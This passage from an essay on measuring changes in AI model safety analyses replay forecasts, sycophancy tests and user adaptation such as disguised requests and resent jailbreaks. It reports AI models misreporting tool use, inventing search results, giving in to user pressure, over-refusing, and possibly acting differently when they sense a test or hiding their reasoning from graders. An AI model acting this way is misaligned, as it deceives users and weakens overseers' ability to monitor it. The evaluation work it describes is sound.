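The natural effect needs two further assumptions. The first is that no unrecorded variable affects both the version and the prompt, which random assignment guarantees. The second is that, among users with the same baseline variables, the prompt a user would write for the old version is unrelated to how the new version would respond to any given prompt from that user. This second assumption is called the cross-world assumption, because it links what one person would do under two versions when each person uses only one. *Challenges in Statistics* points out that randomisation can't enforce it and no data can refute it. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) gives an applied example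 in which it fails even though the treatment affects no confounder of the mediator and the outcome.

Log comparisons can avoid the cross-world assumption. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) notes that it becomes unnecessary if each user gets a random draw from the old prompts of similar users instead of their own old prompts. The estimate doesn't change and is still the standardisation used earlier for WildChat, applied within each group of similar users with the old prompts' shares as weights.

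*Model-Robust Direct Effect Under Confounder-Mediator Ambiguity* (2026) studies this calculation for variables that, like prompt wording, could be either confounders or mediators. As with the risky prompts in the first example, whether the result is a total effect or only a direct effect depends on why the prompts changed, and that can't be determined from the calculation.

Replay makes most of these assumptions unnecessary, because researchers can send the old prompts to the new model and see what it produces. They can do something similar with people by using a crossover design, in which the same respondents complete several tasks. But according to *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026), this works only if earlier tasks don't change later answers. Replay avoids this problem because DALL-E processed every prompt separately and, unlike a person, didn't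 remember earlier ones.

### From image quality to refusals and harm

The DALL-E experiment shows that users can adapt their prompts to a model within 25 minutes, and its decomposition applies to any outcome, including refusals and harm. The 51% and 48% figures do not apply to safety training, however. Participants were paid to get closer to a target, so their adaptation added to the model's improvement. After safety training, users who adapt are often trying to get around the change, and their adaptation offsets part of its effect.

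The experiment also had no conversations and lasted a single session. Some prompts were dropped because they had triggered a safety filter, and those are the most important prompts for studying refusals.

When GPT-4 rewrote one group's prompts in the picture task, the benefit of DALL-E 3 fell by 58%, apparently because GPT-4 added details that the target picture didn't have. If a chatbot's log stores rewritten prompts instead of what users typed, controlling for those prompts removes the effect of the rewriting from the comparison, even though the rewriting is part of the release.

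### Reworded harmless requests

Suppose a new version is stricter, and users with harmless requests learn to explain themselves. A request is careful if the user says what the information is for, and blunt if not.

| Harmless requests | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt wording, as a share of requests | 80% | 40% |
| Refusals of blunt requests | 10% | 20% |
| Refusals of careful requests | 2% | 4% |
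| Overall refusal rate | 8.4% | 10.4% |

The total effect is +2.0 points. With the wording held at the old mix, the new version would refuse 16.8% of requests, so the estimate is +8.4 points. With the wording held at the new mix, the estimate is +5.2 points. Controlling for current wording therefore exaggerates the increase in refusals, because it leaves out the many refusals that users avoided by changing their wording. The larger estimates still have some meaning, because those users had to do extra work that the total effect on the refusal rate doesn't measure.

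Adjusting for something the rewording doesn't change, such as the broad subject, would not cause this error. If every request here is about medicine both before and after the rewording, adjusting for subject still gives +2.0 points.

### Disguised harmful requests

Suppose the new version handles openly harmful requests much better, and the people who send such requests respond by disguising them, for example as fiction.

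| Harmful requests | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording, as a share of requests | 90% | 50% |
| Harmful replies to plain requests | 20% | 5% |
| Harmful replies to disguised requests | 40% | 30% |
| Overall harm rate | 22% | 17.5% |

The harm rate falls by 4.5 points. With wording held fixed, the estimated fall is 14.5 points at the old mix of wordings and 12.5 at the new one, so controlling for wording makes the new version look about three times as protective as it was. If 80% of these users had disguised their requests, the new version's harm rate would have been 25%, higher than the old version's, even though the new version handles both kinds of request better.

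These figures assume that the control separates plain from disguised requests. A classifier's risk score may not, because disguised requests are written to look harmless. Suppose each version also gets nine harmless requests for every harmful one, the harmless requests never lead to harm, and the classifier flags only the plain harmful requests. Over all traffic, the harm rate falls from 2.2% to 1.75%, a total effect of −0.45 points. Among unflagged prompts, it rises from 0.44% to 1.58%, because more of them are disguised requests. Adjusting for the flag gives an effect of −0.31 points at the old mix and +0.33 at the new mix.

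So the direction of the error depends on how well the control detects disguises. Controlling for detailed wording exaggerates the improvement, while controlling with a classifier that misses disguises can hide the improvement or make the newer model look worse.

### Evidence that users adapt to refusals

The best recent evidence on text prompts comes from Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*. They collected 275,635 story requests from WildChat and linked each one to the most similar earlier prompt, so they could follow a user's revisions across conversations. When a prompt had an earlier version, that version was in a different conversation 94.2% of the time. An analyst who assumes that the model has not influenced any opening message would be wrong about many of these requests.

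Refusals changed what users sent next. Among sensitive requests, 17% of the prompts that followed a refusal repeated the earlier text within two hours, compared with 8% after an answer. For the average user, about 36% of the repeats after a refusal succeeded. Repeating the request succeeded 28% of the time in a new conversation and 7% in the same one, among users who tried both. Kireyev also found users resubmitting jailbreaks word for word.

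Unlike rewording, resending adds copies of the requests that a version tends to refuse, which raises a stricter version's refusal rate further. Counting a user's near-identical prompts as one request would remove this inflation, but a harm study should still record whether any of the attempts succeeded.

The evidence that people disguise requests in reaction to refusals is weaker. Deshmukh and colleagues found that 83.1% of the first jailbreaks in chains of revisions were in the opening prompt, which suggests that most people start with a jailbreak instead of turning to one after a refusal. But the method may overstate this because it groups prompts by the wording of their first 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a user who puts a long jailbreak in front of a refused request could appear to be starting a new chain. People may also start with a jailbreak because they learned from refusals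 of other stories.

Users may also switch to another model. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about preparing clinical samples that Opus 5 and several openly available models answered. If biologists then ask another model instead, harmless questions that the new version would refuse disappear from its log, and its refusal rate drops without any change in its behaviour. This is one researcher's account, so it can't show how often that happens.

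Prompts also change for reasons other than refusals. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025 and found a 14.9-point shift from spelling out the requested action to leaving it implicit. Šekrst and Karlić think users have learned how much the model can infer. But the samples don't follow the same people over time, so newcomers with different habits could also explain the shift.

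None of these studies randomly assigned people to a stricter or a more permissive model and recorded what they wrote next. Nahar and colleagues randomised how often a chatbot refused, but their participants rated prepared replies to preset questions. Studies of chat between people, such as *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), provide good evidence that users reword messages to get past filters, but they don't show how much rewording shifts a language model's refusal or harm rate.

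Until someone measures this, an analyst who wants the total effect should control only for prompts that users wrote before seeing any of the new version's replies.

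## OpenAI's GPT-5 releases: rerunning old conversations through a new model

The DALL-E team sent recorded prompts to another model after the experiment ended. OpenAI similarly replays ChatGPT conversations through a new version before releasing it, to forecast how often it will misbehave. Replay solves the overlap problem that made the June 2023 switch so hard to study, because either version can reply to any recorded conversation.

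Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and test it on four GPT-5 Thinking releases: GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. They report the forecasts alongside the rates they later measured in real use, so readers can see where replay works and where it fails.

### From old conversations to a forecast

Deployment Simulation starts with recent conversations from the version in use. The team picks user messages at random and keeps only the conversation prefix, meaning everything up to and including the chosen message. The new version then writes the next reply in an environment meant to resemble ChatGPT. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet tracked. For the known kinds, a grading model labels each new reply, and the share it flags is the forecast. After the release, the team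 runs the same graders on real conversations with the new version and compares the share flagged with the forecast.

The graders have to stay the same between the forecast and the check, because a rewritten grading prompt could change the rates even if the model behaved exactly as forecast. Even an unchanged grader can make more mistakes with one version than with another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports an apparent rise in fabricated facts, but warns that the software for removing personal details may cause false positives, possibly at different rates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. For deceptive behaviour, the graders also read the model's private reasoning, so a version that reasoned less openly could get a lower rate without behaving any better.

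The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. According to Williams and colleagues, about 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each earlier release. The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content that OpenAI's policies forbid or that could harm a vulnerable user, such as sexual content or harassment. The other nine mostly concern deceptive or unhelpful conduct, such as inventing the result of a web search. Most of the 20 categories are rare, and OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

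The sample leaves out business accounts, developers' traffic, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Leaving out business accounts is fairly harmless because it only narrows the population, but leaving out attachments is riskier when comparing versions, because the version itself can affect which conversations are excluded. If a new version reads documents better and people upload more of them as a result, more of its conversations will be missing from the sample.

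### Three rates for one release

Williams and colleagues calculate three rates for each category. Let H_old be the prefixes recorded with the old version and H_new those recorded with the new one:

```
forecast rate   = replay(new, H_old)   new version, old version's prefixes
own-prefix rate = replay(new, H_new)   new version, its own prefixes
production rate = real(new)            new version in actual use
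```

The own-prefix rate and the production rate come from the same model and the same kind of prefixes, so they would differ only by chance if the replay environment were a perfect copy of ChatGPT. Any larger gap measures environment mismatch. The forecast rate and the own-prefix rate come from the same model and environment but different prefixes, so the gap between them measures the effect of changing the prefixes.

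Neither gap shows whether the new model behaves better than the old one. That requires replaying the old version on its own prefixes too, and comparing the result with the forecast rate. The prefixes and the environment are then the same for both models. With mismatch defined as a version's production rate minus its own-prefix rate, the change in production splits up as follows:

```
model change  = replay(new, H_old) − replay(old, H_old)
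prefix change = replay(new, H_new) − replay(new, H_old)

real(new) − real(old) = model change + prefix change
                      + mismatch(new) − mismatch(old)
```

The first two terms are the model part and the prompt part from the DALL-E experiment, with whole conversation prefixes instead of single prompts.

An operator can calculate the model change before release, but the prefix change requires conversations with the new version. OpenAI partly addressed this problem for the coding agents its own staff use. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it took prefixes from a mixture of staff conversations with GPT-5.4 and with an unfinished GPT-5.5, then had both models continue every prefix. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned in several categories, though nearly all cases were low severity. Different tasks can't explain that result, because both models started from the same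 prefixes.

### How good the forecasts were

Replay predicted well whether a category of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's usual test set, a collection of difficult prompts that earlier models had failed on. The comparison covered nine categories of forbidden content across three version changes, for a total of 27 cases. The production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. Replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of those 13, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts.

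The difficult prompts' score looks worse than it should because three of their six errors were for extremism, where no version gave any unsafe replies in the test. Williams and colleagues count such ties as errors. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 large changes and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. Over all 27 cases, including the small changes, replay was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

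The team could identify the large changes only after the release, so a developer looking at a forecast beforehand doesn't know whether the category is one where replay is usually right.

Forecasting the rate itself was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 15 or 7. But rates often change little between releases, so assuming the previous rate will continue is a strong baseline. The table shows some forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

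| | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. For fabricated facts, however, assuming no change would have been much more accurate. Across all 20 categories, replay showed no overall advantage over assuming no change (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less.

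That test scores each forecast by how probable it makes the observed number of cases, so common misbehaviour affects the score most. Replay's loss on fabricated facts almost exactly cancelled its gain on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. A developer therefore couldn't rely on replay to beat the simplest available forecast, although replay may still have been informative in some categories.

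Replay did better in the comparison with difficult prompts (p = 0.047). The team doesn't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the analysis after seeing the outcomes. They also improved the replay software and revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4 came out, but before anyone had looked at the production rates used to check the forecasts.

### Calculator hacking and the replay environment

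Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, is when the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues ran their audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 release and concluded that it would have revealed the behavior before the actual release. For GPT-5.4, replay predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but in production it rose to 35.2.

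New prefixes can't explain most of this factor-of-21 error, because replacing GPT-5.2's prefixes with GPT-5.4's changed no category's replay rate by more than about 2.5 times. The replay environment must therefore account for at least a factor of eight. Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the mismatch arose because the software they used to generate replies differed from the software that serves ChatGPT, a problem they have since fixed. It makes sense that calculator hacking was affected most, since it consists of misusing a tool.

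Better software can't always reproduce a tool's original output, which often depends on websites or files that have since changed. For coding agents, OpenAI has another model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues tested the imitation by asking a judge model which of two continuations was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had little information. This rose to 49.5%, about chance, when the imitator also had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

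Models might also behave better if they recognise a replay as a test. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replays and 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests. Its private reasoning rarely mentioned being tested for alignment, but did so somewhat more often in real use (0.018%) than in replay (0.007%). A comment on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool failures make models suspicious, and that replays without tool simulation contain fewer of them. If so, such replays would also miss any misbehaviour those failures provoke.

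The replay rates in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) leave out the filters and other safeguards that surround the model in production. This difference is useful because it lets an analyst separate the effect of a new model from that of a filter added on the same day. It also led OpenAI to expect lower rates in production than in the card. For harassment, however, the card implies 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies, and Williams and colleagues later found 63.4 in production, so other differences must have outweighed any benefit from the filters.

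Mismatch between replay and production causes less error when both versions are replayed in the same environment. For harassment, GPT-5.1's rate was 70.4 in production but 34.2 in replay. Comparing that replay rate with GPT-5.2's production rate of 56.0 would show a large increase, although the production rate fell. In replay, the rates were 34.2 for GPT-5.1 and 29.2 for GPT-5.2, which correctly shows a decrease. This works only if the environment distorts both versions' rates to a similar degree, which isn't guaranteed if one version uses tools more.

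### When production and replay point in opposite directions

For two categories, the production and replay rates moved in opposite directions when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1. In production, sexual content rose from 53.0 to 88.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and violent wrongdoing (helping with violent crime) rose from 19.7 to 24.9. In replay, sexual content fell from 56.2 to 37.8, and violent wrongdoing fell from 14.8 to 6.2.

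The disagreement alone doesn't show that GPT-5.2 was safer and that its users had started asking for worse things. The rise in violent wrongdoing could easily be chance, since the production rates correspond to roughly 39 and 50 cases in about 200,000 conversations per version. The rise in sexual content, from about 106 to 177 cases, is harder to attribute to chance. But if a few people with long role-plays produced many of those cases, the counts are weaker evidence than they appear, as with the copied jailbreaks in WildChat.

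Another possibility is that the replay environment distorted GPT-5.2's rate. To check this, we need its rate on its own prefixes. Williams and colleagues don't label the prefixes behind each of their replay figures, but the starting rates in their next comparison, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, are most likely GPT-5.2's rates on its own prefixes. If so, we can calculate all the terms.

| Cases per 100,000 replies | Sexual content | Violent wrongdoing |
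|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 in production | 53.0 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.1 on its own prefixes | 56.2 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.2 on GPT-5.1's prefixes | 37.8 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 on its own prefixes | 100.3 | 26.2 |
| GPT-5.2 in production | 88.7 | 24.9 |
| **Change in production** | **+35.7** | **+5.2** |
| Model change | −18.4 | −8.6 |
| Prefix change | +62.5 | +20.0 |
| Change in mismatch | −8.4 | −6.2 |

GPT-5.2's replay rates on its own prefixes are close to its production rates, so a poor replay environment probably isn't the main reason for the disagreement. In both categories, the model change is negative, and GPT-5.2 also gave fewer unsafe replies than GPT-5.1 to the difficult prompts, which supports that result. The prefix change outweighs this improvement.

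The prefix change could be partly an artefact if the team ran GPT-5.2's two replays with different versions of their software. But a general shift towards higher rates wouldn't fit all of the figures, because GPT-5.2's replay rate for hate was lower on its own prefixes (14.3) than on GPT-5.1's (27.6).

Even a genuine prefix change doesn't necessarily mean that people brought different requests. Some of the change may be seasonal, because the GPT-5.1 sample runs from November 12 to December 9, 2025, while the GPT-5.2 sample runs from December 11 to January 31 and includes the holidays. Users may also have changed their opening messages in response to GPT-5.2, as the DALL-E participants did. The change could also come from parts of the prefix that the user didn't write.

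### The old version's replies inside the prefix

Every prefix that extends past the user's first message includes replies from the version that served the original conversation. Those replies are a mediator, since they affect both what the user writes next and how the model responds. Replay holds them fixed as the old version wrote them. It therefore measures the direct effect of replacing only the next reply, whereas in real use the new version also writes all the earlier ones.

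An invented example shows how much this can matter. Each conversation has two replies, and users send the same messages regardless of how the model replies. The old version's first reply is harmful in 4% of conversations and the new version's in 1%. With either version, the second reply is harmful half the time after a harmful first reply and 2% of the time after a safe one, perhaps because the model carries on with a story that has already become explicit.

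| Harmful replies | Old version | New version in replay | New version in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | 4.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Second reply | 3.92% | 3.92% | 2.48% |
| Both replies together | 3.96% | 2.46% | 1.74% |

The harm rate falls by 2.22 points when the new version is used in real conversations, but by only 1.50 points in replay. The second replies don't improve in replay because the new version has to continue from the old version's mistakes. It would have made fewer mistakes in its own conversations.

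Replay can also exaggerate an improvement. In the earlier routing example, using the new version throughout lowered the rate of harmful second replies from 1.7% to 1.5%. In a replay on the old version's prefixes, the new version's rate would be only 1.2%, because those prefixes contain fewer retries of refused requests. The estimated improvement would be 0.5 percentage points instead of 0.2.

Earlier replies could have affected the real figures for sexual content in a similar way. Perhaps GPT-5.2 was more likely than GPT-5.1 to begin a mildly romantic story but less likely to continue one that was already explicit. Its own conversations would then contain more opportunities for later violations, even though it did better on GPT-5.1's prefixes overall. The published rates can't distinguish this explanation from a change in what users wanted.

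Williams and colleagues acknowledge that replaying one reply may not capture how users and the model adapt to each other, but they report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts in preliminary experiments. The GPT-5.4 results are consistent with this. If changed prefixes never shifted a rate by more than a factor of about 2.5, earlier replies probably didn't have a very large effect on that release either, unless other changes in the prefixes offset it.

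For a comparison of versions, though, this finding is weaker evidence than it may seem. The team gives no figures for it. Continuing a conversation for several turns requires a simulated user, and an unrealistic one could introduce as much error as the extra turns remove. The environment also made some forecasts wrong by a factor of eight or more, which would make a modest gain hard to see. A simulation that starts from an old prefix keeps the old version's replies, however many turns it adds. For GPT-5.2, the replay rate for violent wrongdoing was about four times as high on its own prefixes as on GPT-5.1's, so the GPT-5.4 result may not hold for every release.

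A simpler check would be to report the rates separately for first replies and later ones. If GPT-5.2 gave more sexual content in production even in its first replies, earlier replies couldn't have caused that part of the increase, because there were none. If the increase appeared only later in conversations, earlier replies would be a much more likely cause. Williams and colleagues sampled user messages from anywhere in a conversation and don't report this breakdown. Sampling messages rather than conversations also gives more weight to long conversations, which have the most earlier replies.

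### Changes within one release

Misbehaviour rates also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues calculated weekly rates within each of the earlier releases and compared that variation with the change from one release to the next. For the median category, the variation within a release was larger than the change between releases. The change between releases was larger only in the categories with the most variation.

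Some of the weekly variation is noise. GPT-5.2's 200,000 conversations cover about seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week. A category with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would average about three cases a week, but could easily have one or six in any given week. The weekly figures are more reliable for a common category such as fabricated facts, which has about 70 cases a week.

OpenAI also updates the system prompt and makes other adjustments during a release, and the team points out that these confound the weekly comparison. An updated system prompt can change the model's behaviour even if the user's messages stay the same. In a replay, the analyst therefore has to choose which system prompt to give the new version. Keeping the old prompt better isolates the effect of changing the model, while using the new one comes closer to measuring the effect of the whole release, which OpenAI needs for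 a forecast.

Variation within a release is also a reason to use recent prefixes. The GPT-5.2 conversations in the study end on January 31, 2026, and the team began measuring GPT-5.4's production rates on March 12, so users, news and the product had almost six weeks in which they could change. Williams and colleagues chose a long sampling window because it covers more kinds of conversation, but they now think newer data might have given better forecasts. Newer prefixes would reduce the differences that arise over time, but not those caused by the new version, because even a conversation from the day before the release contains the old version's replies.

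### Replaying WildChat

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write a new final reply for each of 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, then compared the resulting rates with those in production. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent OpenAI conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two versions would have the lower rate in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but not reliable enough to settle a comparison in any single category.

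In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) give some reasons for the larger errors. In about 67% of the sampled conversations, the user wrote at most two messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. WildChat also contains little of the tool use and longer work that people now bring to ChatGPT. Errors in the six categories most closely connected with such work were about 37 times as large as in the others.

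Deceptive behaviour is also harder for outsiders to judge, because they can't see the models' full reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error in the deception categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that judgements about concealed uncertainty worsened most.

The earlier replies in a WildChat prefix come from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the new model continues a conversation that no recent version would have produced. Still, some behaviors appear regardless of which model wrote the earlier replies. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking on WildChat prefixes about as often as in production, even though those conversations took place more than a year before the behavior emerged.

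WildChat is more useful for comparing versions than for forecasting their rates, because every version can continue the same conversations. But the comparison only measures how changing the model affects responses to requests people made to a free chatbot in 2023 and 2024, and a version that does better on those requests may do worse on today's.

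## Anthropic's sycophancy study: topic labels and conversations chosen for past failures

In 2026, Anthropic used a method similar to OpenAI's replays to test whether a new version of Claude was less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI picked its conversations at random, but Anthropic chose ones in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, which makes the result harder to interpret. The study also reports conversation topic and whether the user argued with the model, both of which an analyst might want to control for.

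### Sycophancy in real conversations

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started from a random sample of a million claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026. Keeping only unique users prevented heavy users from dominating the results and left about 639,000 conversations. A classifier picked out about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job.

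An automatic grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, gave only deserved praise and spoke frankly. It classified 9% of the guidance conversations as sycophantic, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. Anthropic therefore concentrated on relationship conversations when training its next models.

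The grader's errors could matter a lot at such low rates. If it wrongly flagged 5% of frank conversations as sycophantic, about half of the 9% it flagged would be false alarms. Anthropic checked only a small subset by hand. In a similar study a year earlier, human raters agreed with the automatic labels 89.8% of the time on whether Claude had pushed back against the user (Anthropic, *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”*, 2025).

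These figures describe one period and don't compare versions. Opus 4.7 came out on April 16, according to the programmer Simon Willison, so most of the sample predates it. Willison also lists changes to claude.ai's system prompt, including a new instruction not to give precise diet or exercise advice to users who show signs of disordered eating. A before-and-after comparison of health conversations would therefore have mixed the effects of the new model and the new prompt.

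### Continuing conversations that had gone wrong

Anthropic compared versions using conversations that people had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier models had been sycophantic. It gave part of each conversation to a newer model as if that model had written the earlier replies, a technique called prefilling, and graded the next response. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. Across all guidance topics, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, another new model, both had lower rates than Opus 4.6.

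Anthropic had trained both new models on invented conversations about relationships. In these, the user applied the kinds of pressure that had led Claude to give in, such as criticising its first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. The model wrote two responses to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour.

Anthropic doesn't claim that this training caused the improvement, because many other things change between model generations and it had no model trained without the new data to compare against. Showing causation would require a controlled pair like the one in the safe-completion study, whose models were meant to differ only in their safety training. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's users aren't a representative sample of people and that automatic graders can misjudge conversations.

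Prefilling also makes the test measure whether a newer model can recover from an older one's mistakes rather than how often it responds well from the start, as Anthropic explained in an earlier post on users' wellbeing. That post's results on suicide and self-harm show how much this difference can matter.

| Appropriate responses | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% |
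| Multi-turn test scenarios | 56% | 86% |
| Prefilled real conversations | 36% | 91% |

The newer model's advantage is 1.4 points in the first test, 30 in the second and 55 in the third. So an analyst can't conclude from the halving in the sycophancy test that Opus 4.7 lowered the rate in real relationship conversations from 25% to about 12%.

Two tests can rank models differently. In the same post, Anthropic tested sycophancy by prefilling a broad set of older conversations, and Opus 4.5 corrected course 10% of the time, compared with 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Yet in long simulated conversations, both models scored at least 70% lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1. Anthropic had not filtered the prefilled conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction.

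Recent models can also sometimes detect that they didn't write the earlier replies. If that makes them more likely to abandon a flattering position, prefilling will make them look better at correcting their own mistakes than they are.

### Selecting on the old version's failures

Choosing conversations because an earlier version failed in them creates two problems. The first arises even if the versions behave identically. Suppose each fails at random on 10% of prompts. An analyst takes 1,000 prompts from the old version's log, keeps the 100 on which it failed, and sends those to the new version, which fails on about 10. The failure rate appears to fall from 100% to 10%, even though the new version is no better.

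Rerunning the old version on the same 100 prompts removes this error, because the old version will also fail on about 10 of them this time. Anthropic's description of its results indicates that it graded every model on a newly written response, so it apparently reran Opus 4.6 too.

The second problem remains after a rerun. Suppose the versions have different weaknesses, but fail equally often overall.

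| Failure rate | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| First half of prompts | 20% | 0% |
| Second half of prompts | 0% | 20% |
| All prompts | 10% | 10% |
| Prompts on which the old version had failed, rerun | 20% | 0% |

All of the old version's recorded failures come from the first half. The new version never fails there, so a test built from those failures makes it look perfect and leaves out the failures it does have.

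The general result is easy to write down. Let p_i be the old version's chance of failing on prompt i and q_i the new version's. If the analyst keeps the prompts on which the old version failed once, and then reruns both versions, the expected difference is:

```
new − old = Σ_i p_i × (q_i − p_i) / Σ_i p_i
```

Each prompt counts in proportion to the old version's chance of failing on it. The result is a real version effect, but for a mix of prompts weighted towards the old version's weaknesses. It shows whether the developer fixed known problems but provides little evidence about new ones. OpenAI's difficult prompts, which earlier models had failed on, have the same limitation.

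Adding the new version's failures to the test set helps, but doesn't always solve the problem. In the example, taking 100 failures from each version gives both a rate of 10%, which is correct. Suppose instead that the new version fails on 10% of prompts in both halves. Then 150 of the 200 pooled failures come from the first half, and rerunning them gives 15% for the old version and 10% for the new one, though their overall rates are equal. The pooled set makes the version whose failures are more spread out look better. A random sample of prompts, chosen without regard to how either version replied, avoids this bias.

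How much the selection favoured Opus 4.7 depends partly on which models supplied the conversations. Anthropic says only that they came from prior generations, and both of its published examples come from Sonnet 4.6. If Opus 4.6 supplied some of them, the test set over-represents its weaknesses. If they all came from other models, none were chosen for either Opus version's own failures, but Opus 4.6 may still share more of those models' weaknesses than Opus 4.7 does. Anthropic had also trained Opus 4.7 on patterns from earlier sycophantic conversations, and those patterns are probably common in the test set.

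The halving therefore probably overstates the improvement across all relationship conversations. The finding that sycophancy fell is more credible. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) tested 60 models from several developers in nine scenes where a user applies pressure, and also found that newer models hold their position more often than older ones.

The feedback button also affects which conversations are selected, because people press it in reaction to a reply. The test set leaves out flattery that users didn't enjoy enough to praise or notice enough to report. If a new version's flattery is more subtle, a test built from reported conversations could miss it.

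### Why pushback is a poor control

Anthropic gives two reasons for the high sycophancy rate on relationships. Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of these conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic suggests that Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral under pressure, especially when it has heard only one side of a story.

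But the difference in how often users push back explains very little of the 25%. If pushback is 6 percentage points more common and raises the sycophancy rate from 9% to 18%, the overall rate rises by only about half a percentage point. Most of the gap must have other causes, such as the one-sided accounts or a much stronger effect of pushback in relationship conversations.

The model version affects how often users push back, even though an analyst comparing versions might want to control for pushback because it is associated with a doubled rate of sycophancy. A model that tells people they are partly to blame for an argument will provoke more objections than one that takes their side. In this invented example, the new version is franker at first but often gives way when users object.

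| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with pushback | 10% | 30% |
| Sycophancy rate with pushback | 40% | 35% |
| Sycophancy rate without pushback | 10% | 5% |
| Overall sycophancy rate | 13% | 14% |

Controlling for pushback, the new version's sycophancy rate is 5 points lower, whichever version's pushback rate the analyst uses for both. The total effect is a 1-point increase in sycophancy. The new version is less sycophantic both with and without pushback, but its frankness leads to pushback in many more conversations, and sycophancy is common in those.

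The 5 points may not even be the direct effect, because the users who object to blunt replies may differ from those who object to gentle ones. Matching on a user's second message has the same problem.

Early results from a University of Oxford lab are consistent with franker replies provoking more pushback from users. In a pilot that gave outside researchers aggregated data on Claude conversations, refusals and disagreement from Claude were associated with user pushback (Anthropic, 2026). The association doesn't establish the cause, since Claude may sometimes have disagreed because a user was already arguing. But Anthropic also trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more and found in testing that this could feel excessive to users.

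In Anthropic's later assessment, Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A model that disagreed with everyone would have a sycophancy rate of zero, so a comparison should also report how often each model gives wet blanket responses.

Test designers, unlike log analysts, can hold pushback fixed by writing the user's objections in advance. Among the sycophancy tests reviewed in *FIGS* (2026), SycEval uses a scripted rebuttal and SYCON Bench a fixed debate script. Every model gets the same objections, so differences in the results can't come from differences in pushback. This measures a controlled direct effect, which leaves out any extra pushback that a franker version would provoke. *FIGS* itself and the SPINE test bring back some of this pushback by using simulated users who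 adapt to the model's replies. Scripts don't solve the grading problem, though. SycEval counts every changed answer as sycophancy, even when the user's objection was right.

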